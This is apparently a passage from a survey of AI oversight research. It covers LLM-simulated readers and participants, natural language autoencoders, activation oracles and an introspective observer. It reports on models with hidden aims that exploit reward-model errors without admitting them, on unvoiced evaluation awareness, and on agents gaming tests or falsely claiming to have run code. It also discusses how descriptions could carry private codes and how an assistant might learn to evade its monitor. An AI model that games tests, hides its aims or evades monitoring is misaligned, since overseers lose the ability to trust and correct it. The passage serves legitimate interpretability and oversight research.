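If people would otherwise guess between SAEExplainer's two texts, its explanations raise their accuracy by 37 percentage points, and those of Activation Oracles raise it by 13. Accuracy without the explanation has to be subtracted because a person, like Chen's rules, may find the answer without it. The survey applies this measure to a model's behaviour in general, and researchers also use simulators that predict a model's outputs instead of its neuron activations.

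A simulator could also learn h directly. Choi and colleagues propose collecting the activations that people would predict from a description and training the simulator on them. This would make it a simulated reader in the full sense, and "type K7" would score badly. Developers could still use the existing simulator to check the description against the network, and use the new one to estimate what people would predict from it.

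Human data already exist for image networks. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, released more than 130,000 human responses to tasks that test how well people understand single units, each with the person's choice, confidence and reaction time. Two properties that might be expected to make a unit easy to understand, responding to one small area of the image and rarely being active, had no meaningful relation to people's performance. The machine interpretability score, introduced in 2024, predicts performance on such tasks automatically. It addresses only the second job, since it estimates whether people can work out what a unit responds to from example images, with no written explanation to be true or false. Zimmermann and colleagues also suggested that developers could use such a model to train networks with more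 interpretable units. That would put a frozen reader under the same pressure as the one in the coding example, and the units might come to score well without being easier for people to understand.

Whose predictions to collect depends on the language of the explanations. Huang and colleagues consider limiting explanations to a stricter subset of English, because it is often unclear which cases ordinary phrases cover. They point out that readers would then need special training, and that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might serve better. The simulator would then have to learn from people who know the language instead of crowd workers. An expert who can read a program can also run it on the text and compare the result with the neuron.

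## Simulated participants in tests of explanations: readers that skip the text

Someone who has understood an explanation of a model should be better at predicting what the model will do. Simulatability tests measure this. Usually, human participants study explanations of a model's outputs and then predict its outputs on new inputs, and researchers count the correct predictions. Comparing many kinds of explanation this way requires many paid participants, so some researchers now use a language model instead.

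Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, did this for concept-based explanations, which resemble the concept lists in the coding example. The model they explain is a classifier, such as one that reads short biographies and names each person's occupation. An extraction method finds directions in the classifier's activations and treats each one as a concept. The explanation shows a concept as the few words that activate it most strongly, along with a rating of how much it counts for or against each occupation. The test has three phases:

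1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's answers and, in some versions, the concepts behind each answer.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers on new texts. It gets no explanation of these answers, because that would give them away.

The score is the share of new texts on which the prediction Ψ(x) matches the classifier's answer f(x):

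score = (1/n) Σ 1{Ψ(x) = f(x)}

where 1{…} is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Half of the texts are ones that the classifier gets wrong, so a simulator cannot do well just by giving the correct class.

Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator and ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, extraction method and prompt for about $7. The simulator's predictions were best with concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents each activation pattern as a sum of parts. Its predictions were worse with concepts from singular value decomposition, another way of splitting up the activations, than with no explanation, although this method scores well on several standard metrics. The ranking of methods was nearly the same with two Gemini models as simulators.

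Agreement among language models does not show that people would agree with them. Poché and colleagues cite a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues in which model and human results correlated highly, but they admit there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way. They also found that explanations made no detectable difference when the prompt used the real class names, which suggested that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only in a second set of tests, which replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

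### A simulator that already knows the task

Two members of the ConSim team and new colleagues followed up on this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used six datasets, covering biographies, film reviews, news topics and emotions in short posts. Their four simulators, Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, had 8 to 15 billion parameters. Besides concepts, they tested attributions, which rate how much each word influenced an answer, and rationales, which justify an answer in ordinary prose. For each dataset they drew 50 samples of 40 texts, 20 for the simulators to learn from and 20 to predict. For biographies and one of the emotion datasets, they did this separately for several groups of three easily confused classes.

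The barest prompt contained only the task description and the class names. The simulator had no explanations and had never seen the classifier answer anything, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Because half of the texts are classifier errors,

score = ½ × (agreement on the classifier's correct answers) + ½ × (agreement on its errors)

A simulator that always gives the true class matches every correct answer and no errors, so it scores 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator that matches every correct answer must also match 40% of the errors, which adds 0.2 through the second term. One that misses some correct answers must match more than 40% of the errors.

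So the most likely reason for a high score on the bare prompt is that the same texts mislead both the simulator and the classifier. Solving the task perfectly does not produce such a score. If the classifier mistakes a surgeon's biography for a physician's, the simulator probably does too. On the IMDB film reviews, where the task was easy, the simulators gave the true class over 90% of the time on the bare prompt but matched the classifier on only 45–53% of texts across all prompts. Seeing the classifier's mistakes among the examples did not lead them to predict similar ones.

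Explanations had little effect on the simulated participants' predictions. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, average scores were between 0.64 and 0.68 with every type of prompt. Concepts generally added one to three points over the matching prompt without them. Attributions reliably improved scores only for Qwen, and rationales did so for none of the three. Llama scored lower with every kind of explanation. Each average rests on 10,000 predictions, so even gains this small can be statistically significant. On average, any two prompts led to the same prediction for 77–90% of texts, even when one was the bare prompt.

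The quality of the explanation hardly seemed to matter either. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for dentists was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", which counted in favour of classifying someone as a dentist. Another method's was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted against it. The first would tell a person more about dentists, but Qwen averaged 0.712 with either method. Explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when it disagreed with them, generally lowered the scores.

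This may be because the simulators ignore useful explanations, or because the explanations add little to the simulators' prior knowledge. The paper favours the first possibility because the same pattern appeared with three quite different kinds of explanation, but it acknowledges that its results do not prove that simulators ignore the explanations. The gains were clearest on groups of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helps least. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, since people would turn to descriptions of an internal state mainly when they could not judge a case otherwise. All four simulators were small models that answered without reasoning first. A larger model might use explanations better, though it would also have more prior knowledge of the task.

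### Hidden names and leaked labels

ConSim's remedy was to hide the class names. A simulator given only the labels "Class_0" and "Class_1" cannot use prior knowledge about surgeons until it works out which label refers to them, but the explanations can reveal this. To show this, the replication added a deliberately empty method whose concepts are just the class names. Its explanation is that the concept "surgeon" counts in favour of Class_0, which gives no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

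When the real names were visible, this method did no better than no explanation (the difference was 0.002). When the names were hidden, it beat the best other concept method by 0.022 and no explanation by 0.138. Once the simulator knows what the labels stand for, it can go back to classifying the texts itself. Genuine concepts may also score well partly for this reason, since "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies the dentists' class almost as plainly as "dentist". Deleting class names from the explanations would not help much, because synonyms would still identify the class. The paper instead recommends including a leaking method like this one in every comparison, to show how much of a score leakage could explain.

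### What a knowledgeable reader hides

A simulated reader that answers from its own knowledge can make useless descriptions look useful. In an invented example, people judge 60% of the coding model's patches correctly without a description and 61% with one. The simulated reader is better at programming, and judges 84% correctly without a description and 86% with one. An operator who sees only the 86% may conclude that the descriptions are informative and easy to read, even though they raise accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

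Comparing the reader's labels with people's would reveal the problem. With yes-or-no labels, a reader that is right on 86% of patches and people who are right on 61% can agree on at most 75%, so the reader's fidelity is low. But operators who check only accuracy may mistake this for success, because the reader scores higher than the people it is supposed to copy.

The reason for looking inside the model is to find faults that the coding model represents but the patch does not show. If the simulated reader gets its answer from the patch, its labels will also miss these faults. Operators can test for this by measuring separately how much the description adds for people and for the simulated reader. Hiding the patch from the reader is not enough, because the describer could judge the patch and leak its verdict in the description, much as explanations leaked the class names.

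Explanations can have a large effect on a model reader when they contain something it has not already worked out. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three language models questions about Wikipedia passages. A fourth model, GPT-5-mini, saw one question with a model's answer and predicted that model's answer to a second question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the first answer and then with one. The gains in exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions were as follows.

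| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Short justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

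The reworded evidence was more fluent than the templates but much less helpful than a quoted sentence. A describer that writes fluent prose may therefore help a reader less than one that points to the evidence.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gains, but much of the gain was not specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Reasoning written by one of the models, Llama, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 on average. In one example, the second question asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. GPT-5-mini first guessed 1890. After reading in the reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. That fact would have helped predict the answer of any careful reader. Only the difference between the two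 gains, about 6 points, seems to come from information about Llama in particular.

Hong and Roth had no human readers and leave open how closely such results match what people would do. Few studies compare people and a model using the same explanations, and the one described earlier was small, with three people and GPT-5-mini. A useful comparison would also include a condition without explanations, since a person and a model might otherwise agree because both already know what dentists do.

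### Centaur and the problem of validating simulated people

Social scientists face a similar question when they replace participants in experiments with language models. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) fine-tuned on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all transcribed into text. The published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, contrasts Centaur with theories that each cover one area. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between options but not how they learn, plan or explore.

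Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people and whole experiments that were not in its training data. They scored it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice a person made. A model that gives that choice 80% scores 0.22 and one that gives it 50% scores 0.69, so lower is better. On this measure, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did. It also handled familiar experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure, and experiments from areas not covered in training.

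A model can also do well on such a test while skipping the text. Centaur is given a participant's earlier choices when it predicts the next one. If someone has pressed the left key nine times in a row, a model can predict a tenth press without understanding the instructions. Binz and colleagues also ran a harder test in which Centaur continued from its own earlier choices instead of a person's, and they compared its patterns of behaviour with those of humans. A simulated reader needs the same kind of test, because if a specialist's previous fifty labels are mostly "broken", a model may predict the next label fairly well without the description.

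Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that Centaur predicts behaviour remarkably well, but raises theoretical concerns about this interpretation. Much of that dispute does not matter for labelling descriptions. Operators could use a simulated reader that produces a specialist's labels through a completely different process, as long as the labels still match when the descriptions change. But a match is less certain when the processes differ, and a test on familiar descriptions would not show where the labels diverge.

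*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers justify using simulated participants. Many compare a model with people in some experiments, find similar results, and then rely on the model in experiments where they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. They count Centaur's tests as an example with an especially broad conclusion, since Binz and colleagues say Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. They object that similarity in one set of experiments cannot rule out systematic errors in another.

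The largest comparison they cite covers 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If operators used simulated participants with both of these rates to test 100 changes to the format of their descriptions, and 20 of the changes mattered to people, the tests would show effects for 16 of those 20 and for 66 of the other 80. Only about one in five of the effects found would be real. This calculation is pessimistic because both rates are the highest for any model and some of the original experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect.

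In these experiments the simulated people responded to things that real people ignored, whereas the simulators in the replication of ConSim barely responded to explanations. Simulated readers can therefore err in either direction, so operators cannot correct the results by always adjusting them the same way. They need human data on the kind of description they want to use.

One study in the review used a fairer measure of how closely a simulation matches an individual. Researchers interviewed 1,000 people, built a simulation of each, and gave the people and the simulations the same survey. The people took it again two weeks later, and the researchers divided each simulation's agreement with its person by that person's agreement with themselves. The simulations scored 85%. If people repeated 80% of their answers (an invented figure), that score would mean the simulations matched 68% of the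 answers. To get the same baseline for a simulated reader, operators could have specialists relabel some old descriptions without seeing their earlier labels.

### Correcting the average

Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which collects human answers to some of the questions and uses them to correct the simulated answers to the rest. For an average, the simplest version is

corrected average = average of f over the large set + average of (y − f) over the small set

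where f is the simulated answer and y the human one. The small set has both kinds of answer, the large set only simulated ones.

Suppose a simulated reader labels 30% of 10,000 descriptions "broken". On another 400 descriptions, the simulated reader labels 29% "broken" and specialists label 36% "broken". Adding this 7-point difference to the 30% gives an estimate that specialists would label 37% of the large set "broken". If the reader and the specialists disagree on 15% of the shared descriptions, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 points using the 400 specialist labels alone. Without the simulated labels, the operators would need about 600 specialist labels to get the same precision.

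The method works even if the reader is biased, provided that the 400 descriptions are sampled at random from the same kind of descriptions as the rest. It will not work for next month's descriptions if the describer has changed. It also corrects only the average, so the operators learn that the reader missed some broken patches but not which ones, and they have to decide about each patch separately. Calibration is therefore better suited to comparing two describers, or estimating how often a model produces broken patches, than to blocking a particular patch.

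### Limiting what the simulated person knows

Researchers can also try to stop a simulator from using knowledge that the person would not have. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* trains simulated users to write hidden thoughts. In the training data, these thoughts may refer only to what a user could observe, such as whether an answer has the right format, and may not include judgments the user lacks the knowledge to make. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the thoughts, along with the ratings, from records of real conversations. In the main comparison, the largest trained simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with Gemini's, which is evidence of fidelity to Gemini's idea of a user.

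KnowSim goes further and keeps an explicit record of what the simulated person understands. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWSIM*, built it to test how well chat assistants explain things to people with different levels of knowledge. A language model first breaks a topic into concepts and notes which ones a person must understand before others. The simulated user starts out unaware of some, struggling with some, and with a partial or good understanding of the rest. After each answer from the assistant, a language model judges how well the answer explained each concept, and fixed rules update the record:

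- A good explanation moves a concept up one level. A passing mention only moves it from "unaware" to "struggling".
- A concept cannot rise beyond what the user's understanding of its prerequisites allows.
- If the exchange involves too many unfamiliar concepts at once, the user absorbs less.
- The user forgets nothing during the conversation.

The levels are numbered from 0 to 3, and the knowledge gained is the final level minus the starting level, summed over all concepts. In one example, a patient and a doctor ask the same question about lymphoma and get the same dense answer. The simulated patient learns nothing because the answer exceeds the patient's capacity, while the doctor learns one new concept.

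The language model behind the simulated patient may know a great deal about lymphoma, but the rules determine how much the patient has learned. The patient's messages can still reveal knowledge the patient shouldn't have, because they are written by a language model that is told not to mention concepts the patient is unaware of.

Lee and colleagues compared KnowSim with 705 conversations between real people and assistants, about either competition mathematics or questions from a professional field that interested the participant. They used a test to sort participants into novice, intermediate and advanced users. Each participant talked to three assistants, which differed either in the underlying model or in how they explained things. Where people's results were clearly better with one assistant than another, Lee and colleagues checked whether KnowSim also favoured that assistant.

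| Comparisons where KnowSim agreed with people | Mathematics | Professional questions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 13 of 13 | 10 of 12 |
| Intermediate and advanced users | 14 of 24 | 16 of 23 |
| All | 27 of 37 (73%) | 26 of 35 (74%) |

Lee and colleagues calculate that chance would produce totals like these about 3 times in 1,000. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation treats the comparisons as independent. Several measures come from the same conversations, and if people prefer assistant A to B and B to C, comparing A with C adds little information.

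The knowledge record also improved only slightly on simpler methods. Interaction quality was the only measure that all the simulators could produce. On that measure, KnowSim agreed with people on 77% of 22 comparisons, while a simulator with a written user profile and a fixed level of knowledge agreed on 73%, a difference of one comparison.

These figures concern group averages, so KnowSim could rank the assistants correctly for novices in general and still be wrong about what any one novice understood. A simulated reader, however, has to give the right label for each description. KnowSim's rules could still help with that. Developers could record which concepts a specialist has studied and prevent the simulated reader from relying on any others. But they would have to find out from specialists how people learn such concepts, since KnowSim's rules come from general theories of learning.

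KnowSim was also least reliable for the people that a specialised simulated reader would need to imitate. Its agreement with people was exactly at chance for intermediate users in mathematics and 62% for advanced users with professional questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that more knowledgeable people judge a conversation by more than what they learn from it, and note that KnowSim does not model frustration or boredom. They advise against substituting it for studies with people.

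## Natural language autoencoders and trained observers: readers that need no human labels

Lee and colleagues advise against replacing people with their simulator, but some questions about a model can be answered without people. If a reader predicts from an activation that the coding model will refuse a request, the operators can run the model and check. If a describer turns an activation into text, they can test whether the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation. These checks use computation instead of specialists' time, so developers can train describers and readers on millions of examples without human labels.

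They also change what training rewards. In the vault example, training penalised the reporter for being right where the labellers were wrong. A reader trained on recorded facts scores worse if it repeats people's mistakes, as long as somebody has recorded the right answer.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to audit its Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of less than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

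‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

An FVE of 0.7 therefore means that the error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give. Training has three steps:

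1. The researchers cut passages of text at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next.
2. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
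3. The verbaliser writes its own descriptions of new activations. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions that lead to small errors more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far in style, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

For the three Claude models in the study, the FVE ended up between 0.6 and 0.8. Nobody labelled any activations, but the first step trains the verbaliser on another model's guesses about what a language model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

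### What keeps the words in their ordinary meaning

The loss does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English. When the researchers skipped the first two steps in early experiments, some verbalisers wrote garbled text while the FVE kept rising. ARC had worried about such a private code in its contest, and here one arose without anyone designing it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a subtler code in the finished systems by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how far the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French made little difference, and the difference did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but those rewrites also removed information, so the drop is not clear evidence of a code.

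These tests would catch a code that depends on spelling, word order or the choice between synonyms, but not one that depends on meaning. Suppose the verbaliser names King Jungjong whenever a passage concerns the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the reconstructor has learned that the name signals those records. Paraphrase and translation preserve the name, so the FVE stays high. A human reader will believe that the passage mentions the king, even if it doesn't.

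NLA descriptions contain many claims of this sort. A smaller Claude model checked individual claims against the passages and found a substantial share to be false. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually related to the passage. For example, one description of a text on Korean historical records referred to a chronicle that the text never mentions. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims worsened reconstruction most on average, followed by false claims related to the passage, then unrelated false claims. Some false claims therefore seem to help the reconstructor.

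Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, base their criticism on this gap. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text can still describe the activation incorrectly.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap in one publicly released NLA, using the reconstructor as the judge. In the first test, the judge correctly matched an activation with its own description, rather than with one from another conversation, in all 320 comparisons. In the second test, the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to assert content absent from the conversation. The judge chose the original only 60.2% of the time over 35 cases, about one and a half standard errors above chance. When an uninvolved model reworded a description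 but kept its meaning, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description, so Denamganaï rules out private wording as the cause.

The second result may make the descriptions look slightly worse than they are, because the experiment assumes that the verbaliser's description is true. If the original claim was false, neither version was true and the judge had no reason to prefer either. However, the reconstructor has advantages over the person it stands in for. It trained with the verbaliser, and the test compares its output with the real activation, which no overseer could do by eye. The changed claims were also all about the conversation, which anyone can look up. Claims about what a model plans or intends, which matter more for oversight, remain untested.

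It is unclear whether training makes the false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that the standard method adds more unsupported details as training continues, even as the text becomes more useful for predicting behaviour. The two studies used different models and measures, so both may be right.

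Chen traces part of the problem to the loss. Suppose one description narrows a number to either −1 or +1, with equal chances, and another implies a bell curve around 0 with the same spread. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so both descriptions get the same loss even though the first is more specific. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. On three families of open models, it kept the gain in usefulness while slowing the growth in unsupported claims.

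A better test for private meanings would use a reconstructor that was not trained with the verbaliser. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from a jointly trained reconstructor and an independent one. It also judges individual claims in two artificial settings, a story and a marketplace, where the researchers know each activation's true content because they filled in a fixed template. An independent reconstructor should do badly on the King Jungjong convention, unless it learns the convention from the same verbaliser's texts.

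### What auditors did with the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read NLA text for its themes, and to trust a specific claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. This approach has led to some discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied, and even before the mention of vodka, the only obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples.

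The researchers also checked some descriptions by intervening in the model. After the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. A test like this could catch a false description in the coding example, but with that success rate, operators would be unsure what a failure means.

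A larger test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and then taught it to exploit 47 of them without admitting it. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting reward-model errors. Agents with an NLA discovered this without access to the training data, a result Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, the usual source of concept lists, did not reliably do better than agents without one.

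Some details of this test favoured the NLA. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its descriptions may have drawn on what that model had learned about the Oxford study as well as on the activation. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The choice of layer mattered too, since an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they often found the documents on the Oxford study almost at once, and an NLA gave no benefit. When they could search all the training data, they mostly searched the later stages and did worse, and in that setting an NLA did help.

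The audits have also looked for signs that a model suspects a test and does not mention it. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. On ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both cases were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from thinking about tests, and tended to fall when they made the questions more realistic. It does not measure how strongly a model believes anything, and on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, it was lower than the awareness the model expressed openly.

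### Who reads the descriptions

Each response had 50 descriptions, too many for people to read, so a language model graded them for signs that Claude believed it was being tested. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and the model agreed with them 97% of the time. This grader is close to a specialised simulated reader. The 97% measures fidelity to the researchers' labels rather than accuracy, because no one can look up whether Claude believed it was being tested. If most of the 186 descriptions contained no mention of a test, a grader that always answered "not aware" would also have scored well. The researchers found the grader hard to design, mainly because a description of an exam-like format is easy to confuse with a reference to an actual evaluation.

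Weaker readers learn much less from the text. In experiments from July 2026, small open models judged whether a coding agent had cheated on its task, while an NLA described the judging model's own activations. A second model then gave a verdict from those descriptions alone. When this second model had half a billion parameters, it performed at or barely above chance. Larger versions, with up to 7 billion parameters, recovered more from the descriptions. At most points in a transcript, the descriptions for a cheating run and an honest run were nearly the same, because both mentioned things like command-line output.

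The descriptions became more useful when the researchers asked the judging model whether the agent had cheated and took the description as it answered. On most of the datasets, a simple word-counting classifier applied to these descriptions detected cheating better than the judging model's own yes-or-no answer. So a weak judge's internal state can contain information that is missing from its answer, and the descriptions can recover some of it. But the classifier had to be trained on transcripts labelled as honest or cheating. The judging model's written reasoning was also a better source than the NLA descriptions, although each caught some cases the other missed.

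None of these experiments measured whether people judge a model more accurately with NLA text than without it. The Russian case shows that experts can get a correct hypothesis from the text and confirm it some other way, but it doesn't show how often the text would lead them to a false one.

### Activation oracles

An NLA writes whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may not be what an overseer wants to know. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations instead. The question contains placeholder tokens, and in an early layer the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

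h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The training answers are facts about the text that produced the activations. Some questions ask about instructions given to the model under study, such as its assigned tone. Others ask for a classification, such as whether a review is positive. In a third task, the oracle produces up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, so any text can supply the answers. About a million examples were enough, and training a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on one high-end processor.

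Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets, though the oracles had never been trained on activations from such models. On models that hint at a secret word without stating it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that looks inside the model. On models that follow a hidden instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Across four main tests, the oracles matched or beat the earlier techniques that look inside the model, and on three they were the best method of any kind.

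An oracle might do this by reconstructing the original text and answering from that, in which case it would add little to reading the transcript. To test this, the researchers taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, gave them prompts containing only a name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The answers were in the model's weights but not in the prompt. The oracles recovered some of them, but not reliably. Those for the open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

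The oracles answer even when they have little to go on, because they weren't trained to express doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their own and saw scores shift by up to 10% when they reworded a question. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up an explanation about choosing a memorable brand name. The researchers consider an oracle's inventions harder to spot than an NLA's, since the question suggests what a plausible answer would be. An NLA that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence than an oracle's answer to whether the model thinks the user is Russian, because the oracle can guess.

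### Predictive concept decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make such answers traceable. They split the oracle in two and allow only a short list of concepts to pass between the halves. The encoder turns each activation a into

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

where W_enc measures how strongly each of 32,768 concepts is present, b is an offset, TopK keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns those back into a vector. The decoder, a lightly modified copy of the model under study, sees only these vectors and a question. Since the encoder never sees the question, it can't tailor its concepts to the answer.

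To train both halves, the researchers cut web passages into three stretches of 16 tokens. The model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the first two. The encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The decoder then practises on questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as their job. The right answers come from conversations where the model's replies to several questions were consistent with one assumption. On two attributes kept out of training, gender and age, the decoder eventually did about as well as a version that could see the full activations. On some harder tasks, the short list reduced accuracy.

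The design seems to solve the problem in the coding example, where a specialist had to learn two hundred concepts. An overseer can ask the decoder a question in English, then look up the few concepts behind its answer. For example, when the model refused harmful requests, its stated reason was usually the user's safety, but the decoder's answer was legal liability, and concepts with labels about liability were active. The researchers present this use as speculative.

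How easily a person can read the list depends on its labels, which come from the automated neuron descriptions of Choi and colleagues. In one example, the model had received a hint that the user was male. The relevant concepts included one labelled as the token "Jeff" in names and places and another labelled as the name "Luis". A decoder can infer from these that the user is a man, but a person might conclude that somebody called Jeff had come up in the conversation. The decoder never sees the labels, so a wrong label doesn't change its answer and misleads only the person who checks the answer.

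### A separate observer in the same model

The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* is a new role within the assistant's own network, with access to everything the network computed while the assistant was answering. Like the vault's reporter, it maps internal states to labels without a description in between, but it learns from sampled behaviour instead of people's opinions.

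In the first stage of training, the observer sees a user's prompt and predicts the answer to a question about the assistant's response. A Claude model writes the question and answer after reading five actual responses. The observer must also infer secret instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate, from a response alone. In the second stage, reinforcement learning teaches it to reason about how the assistant's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt, and to distinguish the assistant's answers from those of four other models. Between these steps, further training keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour.

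The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that had not been part of its training.

| What the observer had to detect | Cases |
|---|---|
| The assistant changes a moral verdict to suit the user | 1,500 |
| It changes an answer to a science question in a dangerous context | 146 |
| It proposes to game the tests in a coding task | 40 |
| It claims to have run code, or to be human | 400 |
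| Irrelevant information about values shifts its estimate, and in which direction | 262 |

They scored each method by AUROC, as Mallen and colleagues did with their probes. AUROC here is the chance that a method rates a transcript with the misbehaviour as more suspicious than one without it.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Separate observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant reports on itself | 0.877 |
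| Assistant trained for honesty in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The lead of 0.907 over 0.877 is larger than it looks. If suspicion scores for good and bad transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, and operators accept false alarms on 5% of good transcripts, an AUROC of 0.907 means catching about 59% of the bad ones and 0.877 means catching about 50%. Neither would be enough on its own where misbehaviour is rare. With 100 bad transcripts among 10,000, the observer, at 0.907, would catch about 59 and raise 495 false alarms.

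The comparison with the two larger models is meant to show that access to the assistant's own computation matters. It probably does, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because both larger models scored well below an outside model that had no such training. Their low scores may be due to the data or the models themselves. The paper also leaves open whether the observer reports on internal states or has just learned to predict the assistant well. The difference might matter to an overseer only when a good prediction of the assistant would misdescribe its internal states.

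The results are also limited because they all come from one model, Qwen3.6-27B, which answered without reasoning first, and the coding test has only 40 cases. When the observer reasoned before answering, its score dropped to 0.823, about level with an outside monitor that also reasoned. Training the observer also improved the assistant's answers to direct questions about its own behaviour, from 0.776 to 0.892, for reasons the researchers could not determine. This suggests that training the assistant could also change the observer. The paper therefore recommends against rewarding the assistant according to the observer's reports, since the assistant might learn to evade the observer, and the same precaution applies to a frozen simulated reader.

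### Experiments as a source of unlimited labels

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* argues that this approach could produce a general overseer. It proposes writing questions about a model as short programs, running them, and training an oversight model to predict the results.

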